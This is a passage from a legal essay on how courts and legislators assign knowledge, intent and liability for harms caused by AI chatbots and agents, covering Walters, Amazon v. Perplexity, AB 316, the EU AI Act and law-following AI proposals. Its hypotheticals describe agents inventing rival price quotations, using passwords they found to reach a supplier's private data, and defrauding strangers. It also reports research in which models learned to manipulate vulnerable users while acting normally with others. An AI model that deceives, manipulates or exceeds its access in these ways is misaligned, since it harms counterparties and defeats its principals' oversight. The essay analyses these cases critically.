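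Using the warnings in this way is odd, because a company that warns its users about false answers is plainly aware that it is likely to circulate false information. The standard that Loeb & Loeb quote is better read as requiring the company to have been aware that the particular statement was probably false, since a literal reading would cover any company that gives such warnings. People at OpenAI can know that some answers in a thousand are wrong without knowing that the answer about Walters is one of them. The majority in *Quoine* faced a similar difficulty with a programmer who could foresee mistakes in general, and asked whether he had meant to exploit them.

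*New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court's leading case on actual malice, also makes it hard to locate a company's knowledge in its software. The newspaper had printed an advertisement containing errors that its own news files would have exposed. The Court held that the newspaper knew the advertisement was false only if the people responsible for publishing it knew, so having the files in its building was not enough. This is stricter than the New Jersey rule that a corporation has notice of whatever is in its records. *Sullivan* suggests that OpenAI would not have known that ChatGPT's summary was wrong even if the training data had included the real court filing.

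A developer can rarely have actual malice about a sentence its chatbot has just generated, because nobody is responsible for publishing that sentence as an editor is for an advertisement. This changes if the person defamed writes to the company, someone there checks the claim, and the chatbot keeps repeating it. Walters never asked OpenAI for a retraction. He also conceded that he had suffered no actual damage, which was Cason's third reason for ruling against him. His case is therefore a poor test of what a claimant with a stronger case could recover.

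### Output that nobody chose to write

The actual malice standard protects publishers because the First Amendment protects speech, and it is uncertain whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. Two days after the *Walters* ruling, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, considered this question in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son killed himself following months of conversations with chatbots on its Character.AI service. The company asked Conway to dismiss the lawsuit, arguing in part that its users had a First Amendment right to receive what the chatbots wrote.

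Conway was not prepared to hold, at that early stage of the case, that the chatbots' output was speech. She drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which considered a social media company that lets an AI model decide which posts are hateful and remove them. Barrett doubted whether any human would have made an expressive choice in that situation. Character Technologies had tried to avoid this problem by relying on listeners' rights, which did not require it to claim the chatbots' words as its own.

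If other courts go further and hold that such output is not speech, a developer could lose the protection that required Walters to prove actual malice. The lack of human choice in the output would then hurt the developer, even though the lack of human knowledge helped the developer in *Walters*. These positions are consistent because why the law protects an utterance is a separate question from who is to blame for it.

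Most of Garcia's claims went ahead, including claims that the service was a defective product. The National Law Review describes a growing number of such cases, including a group of claims that ChatGPT reinforced users' delusions and suicidal thoughts. Strict product liability depends on whether the product was defective, while a claim for failure to warn usually depends on what the product's maker knew or should have known about the danger. A court can rule on either kind of claim without deciding whether the chatbot wanted to hurt anyone.

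### Who enters a website when an agent shops there

All these cases concerned a chatbot's words, but in *Amazon v. Perplexity* the courts had to consider an agent that acts on other companies' websites. The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet with an optional AI agent, the Assistant. A customer can tell the Assistant to buy a toaster on Amazon for under $100, and it will search, compare products and order through her Amazon account.

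Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not authorised to use the store. Perplexity declined to label the Assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block it, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking. To win, it had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or exceeded its authorisation, obtained information as a result, and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

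Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity on 9 March 2026, though she thought the question was close. According to Courthouse News' *Amazon wins block against AI-powered shopping assistant*, she found strong evidence that Perplexity accessed customers' accounts "with the Amazon user's permission, but without authorization by Amazon". On this view, a customer cannot authorize access that the site's owner has refused. Any question about Perplexity's state of mind would have been easy to answer, because Amazon had sent it letters demanding that it stop.

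Chesney treated the access as Perplexity's without much discussion. In *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service* (2026), published on Goldman's blog, Kieran McCarthy complained that Chesney had not considered whether the Assistant was more like a browser or a human assistant who has borrowed the customer's password, or whether agency law mattered. The Ninth Circuit suspended Chesney's order about a week after she made it.

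On 4 August the Ninth Circuit set the injunction aside. Judge Milan Smith began with the text of the CFAA, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer, a word that refers to a person. McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) quotes Smith's statement that the Assistant, however advanced, was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Since the Assistant therefore could not be the one accessing Amazon's computers, Smith had to decide whether the customer or Perplexity was.

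Smith based this decision on how the product works, which Rijo (2026) describes in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. The browser runs on the customer's computer and requests pages from Amazon. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. Smith held that receiving screenshots and sending instructions was not, by itself, entry to Amazon's computers, so the customer, not Perplexity, had accessed them.

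Calling the Assistant a tool does not establish who used it. The definition of "whoever" that Smith cited includes companies, so Perplexity could have been the one using the tool. The result depended on which computer contacted Amazon. If Perplexity ran the browser on its own servers, as some AI companies do with their agents, a court might well find that Perplexity had accessed Amazon, even if the customer had typed the same request and everyone involved knew the same things.

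Smith used the same technical point to distinguish Amazon's main precedent, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). In that case, the Ninth Circuit held a company liable for continuing to use Facebook through its users' accounts after Facebook told it to stop. The judges assumed that the company itself was accessing Facebook and focused on whether the access was authorised. In *BrandTotal*, by contrast, a lower court refused to hold a company liable for a browser extension that passively collected data already on the user's computer. The Assistant does more than that extension, but Smith thought it was similar in the respect that mattered.

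Goldman, in a comment on McCarthy's post, compares the ruling with the copyright case *Cablevision*. The cable company let customers record programmes on its machines, and an appeals court held in 2008 that the customers made the copies because they pressed the button. The comparison connects the Perplexity ruling to the volition requirement that Chatterjee and Fromer criticised. But Cablevision's customers chose the programmes they recorded, while a Perplexity customer who asks for a toaster leaves the company's software to choose every page the browser visits.

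That matters more under California's computer-crime statute, which Amazon also relied on. The statute covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone else to access one. Smith accepted that its definition of access may be broader than the federal one, but held that the claim failed for the same reason. That conclusion seems hasty, because two people can cause the same event, and a company whose servers determine each click plays a large part in causing the access.

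### The customer's position

Smith also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal statute in the defendant's favour. He feared that Amazon's interpretation could expose customers to prosecution merely for using an AI agent. Yet under his own ruling the customer is the person who accesses Amazon, so the customer is the obvious defendant if Amazon tells its customers that they may not use agents.

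The customer would probably not be a criminal. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person exceeds authorised access by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to her, and that an improper purpose is not enough. A customer looking at her own account stays within the parts she is allowed to use. But Amazon could sue her for breach of contract, since Smith noted in a footnote that it could still regulate access through its terms of service.

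Because Perplexity had not accessed anything, Smith did not need to decide whether a customer can pass on her own authorisation to an AI agent, or whether Amazon can prevent it. He stressed that the court was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and that Perplexity might still be liable for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, such as tort. Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal, arguing that the panel had applied the wrong standard of review. On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit continues before Chesney.

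### Whose act and whose state of mind

These courts easily found someone to treat as the actor, but it was not always the company behind the AI system. Rivers attributed the chatbot's answer to Air Canada in a few sentences, and Cason judged OpenAI as the publisher of ChatGPT's words. Smith attributed the Assistant's shopping to the customer, although Perplexity had built the Assistant and was directing it from its servers. A company will probably be held responsible for what an AI system on its own website tells customers, but it may be able to pass responsibility to users if it supplies an agent for them to use on their own computers.

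None of the three rulings included a finding about what the machine itself knew or intended. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that had supported Perplexity's side in the appeal, welcomes this and writes that difficult questions about AI "intent" were irrelevant because the Assistant is a tool. They were irrelevant in that case, but the better explanation is that a human had the intention, since a customer who tells an agent to buy a toaster on Amazon means to enter Amazon's website. In *Moffatt* the claim required no intention or knowledge, and in *Walters* the lack of knowledge meant that the claimant lost.

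Suppose the laptop company's agent finds a supplier's private price list behind a login page, comes across a dealer's password in an old email and uses it to log in. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the agent is a tool, and since it runs on the company's own computers, the company accessed the price list. But the CFAA requires intentional access, and nobody at the company had heard of the price list or the password.

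A court could infer the intention from the general instruction to find cheap laptops, but that would stretch a criminal statute, and Smith's use of the rule of lenity weighs against it. The supplier would have a better chance suing for negligence, because it would not need to prove that anyone intended the agent to log in. It would need evidence that a careful company would have prevented its agent from using passwords it happened to find. Walters failed to produce that kind of evidence.

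## Proposals to judge people and companies by objective standards

If a company's agent uses a password it came across to open a supplier's price list, a negligence claim depends on whether a careful company would have prevented this. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) want courts to apply this kind of test much more widely, including under rules that now depend on what someone knew or wanted.

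Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who teach law at Yale, assume that AI programs, at least current ones, do not have intentions the way humans do. A company could then escape any rule that requires intent by giving the work to a program. To prevent this, they propose treating an AI program as an agent that has no intentions but creates risks, and holding the people behind it responsible for those risks. A business that uses the program would be responsible for what it does on the business's behalf, as an employer is for its staff. Those who design, train or supervise the program, or host it for others to use, would have to take reasonable care. Replacing a person with a machine should not lower the duty owed, so a company whose software does a trustee's work would have to meet a trustee's high standard.

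Part of the proposal keeps the language of intent, because courts would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Ayres and Balkin cite tort law's rule that a person intends the results he knows are substantially certain, but their presumption is much broader, since it also covers results that are only foreseeable. Drivers can foresee that they may one day hit a cyclist, but they don't intend to. If an AI purchasing agent misreads an order form, the supplier's loss is foreseeable, so the presumption would treat an ordinary mistake as a deliberate wrong.

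The rest of the proposal drops intent altogether. Where a rule requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human, a court would ask whether the people who designed, maintained and deployed the AI system acted reasonably. Ayres and Balkin move quickly between judging the agent's behaviour and judging the people who use it, but the two can give different results. Suppose a florist rents a well-reviewed purchasing agent and leaves all its safeguards on, and the agent invents a rival's quotation to get cheaper roses. She is liable if the court judges the agent's behaviour, because a reasonable buyer would not have sent that message, but not if it judges her own conduct, because she took every sensible precaution.

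Making the florist compensate the grower would not be shocking, since employers already pay for the wrongs of employees they chose carefully, and she benefited from the cheap roses. Convicting her of fraud would be harder to justify. Ayres and Balkin include criminal law among the areas where intent causes difficulty, but both of their worked examples are civil, and their argument is much more persuasive for civil cases.

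Ayres and Balkin also explain why the law has subjective standards. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court required prosecutors in an online threats case to prove that the defendant had some understanding of how threatening his messages were. Without that requirement, people might stay silent for fear of misjudging what the law allows. A program has no such fear, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give it the same protection. But a developer pays the damages, and it may respond by making its chatbot refuse to discuss any politician's misconduct, true or not. They answer that a malicious falsehood does not become protected speech merely because listeners want to hear it. That is correct, but the actual malice rule also protects honest mistakes, partly for the benefit of readers, so the argument from listeners' rights still seems to hold.

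### Defamation and copyright

Ayres and Balkin wrote while Mark Walters's suit against OpenAI was still pending. They compare a language model with a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist, because it does not investigate anything before it produces an answer. They would require its designers to choose training data carefully, filter harmful output, test for risks and keep updating the system as new problems appear. Designers would also have to warn users, but a warning would not excuse a careless design. Judge Cason later gave OpenAI's warnings considerably more weight than Ayres and Balkin would.

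The ordinary rules still apply to human users. Someone who designs a prompt to produce damaging claims about a public figure, regardless of whether the claims are true, acts with actual malice if he publishes the result, while someone who merely asks a question should check the answer before repeating it. This partly answers the objection that objective standards blur the difference between accidental and intentional conduct, because any intention the human user had still counts.

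The objection has more force against companies. Suppose one company tells its agent to invent quotations, and another fails to test whether its own agent does. Both have acted unreasonably and owe the supplier the same compensation. A court could award punitive damages against the first company, but it would then have to examine the company's state of mind after all.

Under copyright law, a copyist is liable even without intent to infringe, but "willful" infringement can raise statutory damages to $150,000 per work. Ayres and Balkin argue that a language model can't infringe willfully and that courts should ask whether the humans involved acted reasonably. This standard works for liability, but it leaves open whether a company that was only careless should ever pay the higher sum.

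Their more original suggestion concerns fair use, the American exception that permits some unlicensed copying. Courts normally decide fair use by comparing one new work with one original, which is unworkable for a system that can generate endless new works. Ayres and Balkin would make the defence depend on whether the company had taken reasonable steps to reduce copying. It might have to block outputs that closely match its training data, refuse prompts that contain unlicensed works, and respond when a copyright owner asks for removal. A company that did enough would keep the defence even if its system occasionally produced an infringing passage.

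A Senate bill of December 2023 proposed a similar rule for securities law. It would have removed the requirement of a guilty state of mind and made a firm liable for its AI's violations unless the firm had taken reasonable steps to prevent them. Under such a rule, a firm whose trading agent learned to spoof would have to show how it had tested the agent. Proving that nobody intended to cancel the orders would not be a defense. The drawback is that people who lose money to a well-tested agent would get no compensation.

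### Measuring reasonable care

American judges often explain reasonable care with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A person is negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose, with invented figures, that software to block any quotation missing from a company's records costs $2,000 a year. Without it there is a 50% chance each year that the agent will cost some supplier $10,000. The expected loss is $5,000, so the company is careless if it does without the software. The difficulty is P, which the claimant will rarely know and the developer may never have measured.

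Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, proposes judging algorithms by their results instead. An algorithm would be negligent if it caused injury more often than all actors, human and AI, who engage in the same type of conduct. He thinks comparing AI only with people would be too lenient, because AI should outperform them at many tasks. He also thinks there are often too few algorithms to compare AI only with other AI.

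The invented figures below show how the standard would change as self-driving cars spread. The accident rates stay fixed, and only the miles driven change.

| | Human drivers | Firm A's cars | Firm B's cars | Combined rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents per million miles | 4 | 3 | 1 | |
| Miles at first (millions) | 90 | 5 | 5 | 3.8 |
| Miles some years later (millions) | 40 | 10 | 50 | 2.4 |

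At first there are 380 accidents in 100 million miles, a combined rate of 3.8 per million miles. Firm A's cars have a rate of 3, so they count as reasonable. Some years later there are 240 accidents over the same distance, and the combined rate is 2.4. Firm A's cars now count as negligent, although they drive exactly as before. Diamantis regards this as an advantage because the standard for AI rises as better systems come into use.

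Under this test, a single accident can also decide whether a firm pays for all its accidents or none. In the later period, if Firm A improved its cars so that they caused 23 accidents in their 10 million miles, they would fall just below the combined rate and the firm would pay nobody. With 24 accidents, they would be just above it and the firm would pay for all 24, even though a difference of one accident in a year is mostly luck.

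In Corporate Crime Reporter's interview *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI*, Diamantis accepted that a firm whose car malfunctioned and killed someone would not be liable if its cars were safer overall than the baseline. This is hard to reconcile with how courts treat people, since a driver who runs a red light is negligent even after thirty years of safe driving. Diamantis could reply that a firm controls only the decision to release the software, not each journey, and that the law should encourage it to release whatever makes the roads safer. But the victim's family would lose their case even if the firm had known about the fault and could easily have fixed it.

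Another problem arises if one system takes over. If Firm B's cars did all the driving, the combined rate would be Firm B's own rate, and its cars could never exceed it. A bad software update could raise their accidents from 1 to 6 per million miles without making them negligent. Ramakrishnan makes this objection in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) about medical diagnosis, where most competent doctors may come to rely on the same model. A legislature could deal with it by never letting the baseline rise. Ramakrishnan's other objection is harder to answer. If a general-purpose assistant that runs somebody's house malfunctions and the house burns down, no obvious group of people or machines has a record that could supply a baseline.

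The test has another limit in cases like that of the purchasing agent. Counting injuries is a sensible way to judge accidents, but the law does not excuse a deliberate lie just because other people lie more often. Suppose human buyers invent a rival's quotation in 10% of negotiations and AI agents do so in 5%. The agents would pass the test, although each of the human lies might well be fraud.

The legal scholar Karni Chagal-Feferkorn had earlier proposed a "reasonable algorithm" standard that is closer to ordinary negligence. She noted that quite different bodies of law apply to the same wrong diagnosis depending on whether a doctor or a program made it. Under her standard, courts would ask whether the algorithm's decision was reasonable, as they do with a doctor's decision. The family of the man killed by Firm A's car could then argue about the red light, regardless of the car's overall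 record.

But an algorithm's decision can be reasonable even when its developer acted unreasonably. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a chatbot tells a user that a poisonous mushroom is edible. If the chatbot made this up, one might call it negligent. If it took the answer from a faulty database its developer supplied, relying on the database was perhaps reasonable. The user is just as ill in both cases, and the developer's liability should not depend on the difference. Ramakrishnan concludes that courts should judge the developer's care and not the model's, which seems right.

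Judging developers by an objective standard still requires some way to measure their care. Choi's *AI Malpractice* considers a professional standard for AI developers, similar to the one for doctors. Expert witnesses could testify about that standard, but the largest companies more or less set it themselves, as Eric Goldman observed of OpenAI.

### Reading a company's state of mind from its systems

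Fraud still requires knowledge or recklessness, and courts cannot replace that requirement with a reasonableness standard just because an AI agent is involved. Some scholars would therefore keep the mental element but have courts look for it elsewhere.

The Australian legal scholar Elise Bant argues that a company shows what it intends through the systems, policies and practices it adopts, a model she calls "systems intentionality". A court can read the company's state of mind from them without finding a guilty employee. On her view, if a lender's procedures reliably steer confused customers into loans they can't repay, and the lender keeps those procedures, it intends that result. In *Productivity Partners* (2024), a college had removed two checks that protected prospective students from unsuitable enrolments, and many of them ended up in debt. The High Court of Australia upheld the finding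 that the college had acted unconscionably, and some of the judges drew on Bant's work. The case only partly tests her model, because people at the college knew the risks when they removed the checks.

Diamantis had reached a related position years before he wrote about negligence. Under his inferential approach to corporate crime, jurors would treat the company as if it were one person. They would infer from everything it did, and from the circumstances, what a person who behaved that way must have known or wanted. Erin Sheley's objection that jurors' intuitions are untrustworthy when the actor is not human applies directly to this approach.

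Both approaches would help a supplier if the buyer's agent had invented quotations in forty of its last hundred negotiations. Under Bant's model, a company that keeps using such an agent has made lying part of how it buys. Under Diamantis's, a person who told the same lie forty times obviously knew what he was doing. But the company may truthfully say that no employee ever read the messages. If the court disregards that, it is imputing a state of mind to the company, whereas the jury in *Morissette* had to infer one. A good reason to impute it would be that the company chose the system, profited from it and could have checked it.

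Neither approach helps much in judging a single event. A company's systems show what it generally does, but the $9 laptop offer arrived only once. At most, the purchasing system could show that the company did not care about looking for errors. UNCITRAL's abandoned rule on state of mind had the same weakness.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, apply a similar idea to the AI system itself. They would examine its behaviour and design as evidence about the humans responsible, without making the system a legal person or blaming it. The system's pursuit of goals would stand in for intent, its capacity to predict for foresight, and its safeguards for the standard of care. A court would then draw a graph of who and what caused the harm, and divide responsibility among the developer, any company that adapted the model, the business that deployed it and the user.

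In their main example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates several more agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user gave a lawful instruction and never learned of the copying, so the usual grounds for liability do not apply.

The graph would help a court see where a precaution could have prevented the copying. The safeguards are also good evidence about people, because somebody decided whether to include them. Goal-directedness is much weaker evidence, because even if the agents were clearly trying to copy the material, the user or developer may not have wanted them to. Mukherjee and Chang answer that training shapes such systems to follow patterns in human decisions. But those patterns come from a great many people, who may not include the defendant. Bathaee's objection that a neural network's behaviour reveals little about its designers'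 intentions still stands.

Gervais and Nay take the opposite approach to Ayres and Balkin. They propose a set of factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional under a particular rule, and would then attribute that conduct to a person or company. They keep this separate from legal status, so a court could find an intentional act without making the system a legal person. This would preserve the difference between a lie and a mistake, which a pure reasonableness test loses. It would also put the florist back at risk, because she would be liable for an intentional wrong that she had tried to prevent.

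### When the agent behaves worse than anyone behind it

Ramakrishnan generally defends negligence as the right basis for claims against AI developers, but he rejects the premise that AI lacks intentions. He argues that an agent that can pursue ends in service of its goals can intend things in the relevant sense, whether or not it is conscious. He also identifies a gap in negligence law that matters a great deal for agents that lie.

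An objective standard of care does not help a victim to whom nobody owed a duty of care. Suppose an agent defrauds a stranger to keep its user's online shop profitable, and the agent's developer had carelessly failed to test it for dishonesty. Negligence law generally imposes no duty to avoid causing a stranger purely financial loss, so the developer may not be liable. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants carelessly prepared an inaccurate report on a client, a lender relied on it and lost money, and New York's highest court refused to let the lender recover for negligence. Ramakrishnan compares the developer to a stock trader whose parrot escapes and starts giving investment tips. Nobody who follows the parrot's advice can sue the trader, and existing doctrine does not distinguish the two cases.

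The law could treat an agent's fraud as its principal's, much as it holds employers liable for their employees' wrongs. This would close part of the gap, but Ramakrishnan gives several reasons why it would not close all of it. Employers are liable only for wrongs within the scope of the job, and if an agent sent to buy party supplies starts an unrelated conversation and swindles the other person, it is a stretch to call this part of the job. A model that anyone can download no longer acts for its developer. A company that carelessly tested the model, or supplied bad training data, was never its principal.

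He therefore proposes a new duty for developers to take reasonable care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a human did them. Human conduct is the standard for identifying the harm, but the duty and the fault belong to the developer, unlike in the proposal to give AI agents duties of their own. Ramakrishnan finds some support in *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court allowed a claim against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded an outsider. The loss was purely financial, but the bank knew or should have known from his past behaviour that he might do this. Developers are in a similar position because researchers have already observed deception by leading models in tests. Developers also made the agent, whereas the bank only hired its employee.

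He also proposes a rule of evidence. If a model behaves in a way that would be seriously unlawful for a human, or that defies a clear expectation of safety, that behaviour alone should be enough to get a negligence claim to a jury. The claimant would not need an expert who understands the developer's methods and is willing to testify against it. This rule might have helped Walters show carelessness, but it would not have addressed the judge's other reasons for ruling against him.

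Some of the gap remains. If the developer tested thoroughly, the user was careful and the agent still committed a fraud, nobody was negligent and the victim bears the loss. If a human employee had committed the fraud, the employer would pay. The laptop supplier could still cancel the sale, but that helps little if the buyer has already resold the laptops and gone out of business.

### California's ban on blaming the machine

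The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which the governor approved on 13 October 2025, deals with a narrower problem. It added *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which bars a defendant who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, was concerned about cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide, according to her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

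The statute removes an excuse but does not create a new ground of liability. A claimant must still prove every part of an existing claim, which usually includes showing that the defendant failed to take ordinary care. The defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The florist could therefore argue that the developer was to blame, but neither of them could blame the agent.

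Foreseeability is likely to cause the most trouble. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) mentions critical errors by vehicles, medical systems and home security systems when they meet unusual inputs. In such cases a developer will say that nobody could have predicted what happened, which comes very close to saying that the machine acted on its own. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, argues that a developer should not escape liability because the particular path to the harm was novel, complex or obscure. That fits the general rule, which requires a defendant to foresee the kind of harm but not its exact course. Under that rule, a developer that knows its agents sometimes lie in negotiations can be liable for an agent's lie about laptops without having foreseen that particular lie.

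The statute probably does not help a claimant who has to prove a state of mind. If the supplier sues the laptop company for fraud, the company can answer that no person there knew the quotation was false. The company would then be denying part of the supplier's case rather than raising a defence. Even if the supplier persuaded a court to disallow this answer as the forbidden defence in different words, the supplier would still have to prove that somebody knew.

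### Manipulation that nobody intended

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closer to replacing a mental element. Article 5 bans certain AI systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the technique must have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The Commission's first draft covered only systems whose makers intended to change behaviour, and the final text added systems that have that effect without such intent.

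The word "purposefully" suggests that somebody must have had a purpose. Under the Commission's guidelines of February 2025, as the Future of Privacy Forum describes them, a system can use manipulative techniques even if neither the company that provides it nor the one that deploys it intended any harm. The ban then applies unless the manipulation was incidental and the company took appropriate measures to prevent and reduce it. According to the law firm Freshfields, the guidelines cover techniques that are "designed or objectively aim" to influence behaviour. This wording allows a technique to have an aim regardless of what its makers intended.

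Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the guidelines, that the provider or deployer must intend significant harm. The Act's drafting history and Recital 29 in its preamble both support the Future of Privacy Forum's reading. Under Recital 29, no such intention is necessary if the harm results from the manipulation. The question remains open because the guidelines are not binding and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

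Experiments provide evidence that this kind of manipulation can arise. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes language models that researchers trained to earn a "thumbs up" from users. The models learned fairly extreme forms of manipulation, although nobody had asked for it. They also learned to manipulate the most vulnerable users while behaving normally with everyone else.

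A company that sold such a model in Europe could not rely on its innocent purpose alone. It would have to show that the manipulation was incidental and that its precautions were appropriate. The first is difficult to show if the model reliably picks out the people it can manipulate. On the second, a company that had tested the model only on typical users might honestly have found nothing wrong. A regulator would then have to decide, much as a court does in a negligence case, whether a careful company would have looked further.

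The ban would not cover the invented laptop quotation, because it protects natural persons and a lost discount is hardly significant harm. Under the guidelines, a system that gives false information because it hallucinates is not using a prohibited technique, provided that the company has warned users this can happen. This exception matters for any rule about deceptive machines, because a regulator has to distinguish a hallucination from a deception, and the wording of a false sentence may not reveal which it is. The regulator would have to look at when the system produces such sentences and what it gains by them. An agent that invents lower quotations whenever it is bargaining, but reports its records accurately when its owner asks, is not simply hallucinating.

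## The proposal to give AI agents legal duties of their own

An AI agent that invents lower quotations whenever it bargains has not itself broken any law, because laws bind persons, meaning human beings and bodies such as companies, and an AI agent is not a person. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, accepts that telling AI agents to follow the law is currently rather like telling cows or rocks to follow it, because no law applies to them.

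This is a difficulty for the proposal O'Keefe made with Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter in *Law-Following AI*. They want AI agents to serve their principals loyally but to refuse illegal orders and illegal ways of carrying out lawful ones. They call an agent without those limits an "AI henchman". The laptop company's order was lawful, so only a refusal to use illegal means would have stopped its agent from making up a rival's price. But nobody can require an agent to refuse illegal means without some way to determine which of its actions are illegal.

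### Duties without rights

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that an AI agent could be a "legal actor", their term for an entity whose actions the law treats as the entity's own, and which has legal duties without the rights of a person. They point out that the law already gives rights without duties in some cases, since it protects people in comas and even corpses without expecting them to obey it. Duties without rights are much rarer, and the one example they give is slavery, which they reject as a model for anything. They also concede that once AI agents matter economically, there may be strong pressure to give them rights too.

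They would impose duties on an agent because it can work out what the law requires and change what it does. Nobody blames the knife for a stabbing, but if a knife could tell that someone was about to commit murder with it, and could retract its own blade, they think the law could reasonably require it to do so. On this view, calling an AI agent a tool, as the Ninth Circuit did with Perplexity's Assistant, settles little, because ordinary tools cannot reason about the law. But a legislature that wanted retracting knives would order manufacturers to make them, and it is not obvious what it would gain by also putting the knife under a duty.

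O'Keefe and colleagues would also require people to make sure that their agents follow the law. A statute could apply to anyone who develops, possesses, deploys or uses an AI agent. In their sample rules, developers must take reasonable care that their agents are law-following, and deployers are strictly liable if their agents are not. Other rules would penalise people who knowingly possess or use an agent that does not follow the law.

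A rule against knowing use would change what a person must have known to be liable. In a fraud case over the invented quotation, the purchasing manager has a good defence because she never knew about the message. Under the new rule, it would be enough that she knew the agent tended to lie. The supplier might prove this with a log she had read or a published test.

O'Keefe and colleagues expect even a well-designed agent to break the law occasionally, so they aim their penalties at people who rely on agents with no real disposition to obey it. A single lie by an agent would therefore probably not be enough to trigger a penalty. They suggest, among other things, that a developer should pay damages if its agent was not law-following, violated a legal duty and thereby caused harm.

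O'Keefe and colleagues care most about agents that work for governments. A human subordinate given an illegal order may refuse or fear prison, but an agent built only to do what its principal wants would not hesitate. Immunity rules also make it hard to sue governments afterwards. According to Lawfare's account of the 2025 workshop on the proposal, few participants disputed that liability would deter governments' AI agents less than their human staff. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore test agents for obedience to law before they are deployed in high-stakes government work. They are undecided about private companies, but suggest that the law could at least require developers to disclose which laws they instruct their agents to follow.

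### Finding a state of mind in the agent

Someone would still have to decide whether an act was illegal, and for fraud and most crimes that depends on a state of mind. O'Keefe and colleagues don't think this defeats the proposal. They use the philosopher Michael Bratman's account, in which an intention is largely a plan or disposition to do what furthers an end and avoid what would frustrate it. Software could have such a plan or disposition without feelings. They also doubt that the truth about machine minds matters much here, because a court could use whichever method of inferring or imputing mental states best protects people. They suggest several methods without choosing among them.

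A court could rely on outward signs, for example with a rule that an agent "knows" any information it received while in use. Under that rule, the laptop agent knew that one supplier was asking $9 and others $850. It did not necessarily know that $9 was a mistake, because nobody had told it so, and the court would have to infer that separately. The rule works better for the invented quotation. If the agent had received all the company's quotations and none came from a cheaper rival, it had all the information it needed to know that its claim was false.

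O'Keefe and colleagues would perhaps extend the rule to information that developers taught a model in later training, or that appeared frequently in its original training data. This goes rather far. An agent may receive thousands of pages during one task, and a sentence on page 900 may make no difference to anything it does. If the law treats the agent as knowing that sentence, the agent has only constructive knowledge of it. There may be good reasons for treating it that way, but constructive knowledge does not satisfy a statute that requires actual knowledge.

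To judge the agent's intent, they would look at how developers trained it and what its principal told it to do, since developers train models to follow instructions. The laptop company's instruction is evidence only of an aim to buy cheaply.

The reasoning that many models write out before they act might show more. The laptop agent might have written that it had no lower offer but that claiming one would bring the price down. This would be good evidence that it knew the claim was false, and tort law's rule about substantially certain results would then help to show that it intended to mislead. O'Keefe and colleagues warn against concluding that an agent lacked knowledge or intent because its written reasoning shows none, since a model may leave out whatever actually produced its answer.

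They also hope for help from interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's internal calculations in terms people understand. It might one day show whether a model foresaw a result, which would correspond to knowledge, or treated that result as a reason to act, which would correspond to intent. The philosopher David Chalmers has challenged researchers to build a "thought logging" system that would record a model's beliefs and desires over time.

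In difficult cases, O'Keefe and colleagues would let judges and juries weigh everything together, including the instructions, the agent's general tendencies, the behaviour its owners had tolerated and the circumstances of the incident. They compare this with Diamantis's approach to corporate crime. But they would ask the jury whether the agent had "an objectively unreasonable attitude toward legal constraints and the rights of others". An agent that quotes rivals' prices without ever checking them might well have such an attitude without knowing that a particular price is false. A jury answering this question would apply an objective standard without finding the knowledge or intent that the original law required.

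### Forbidding the false statement itself

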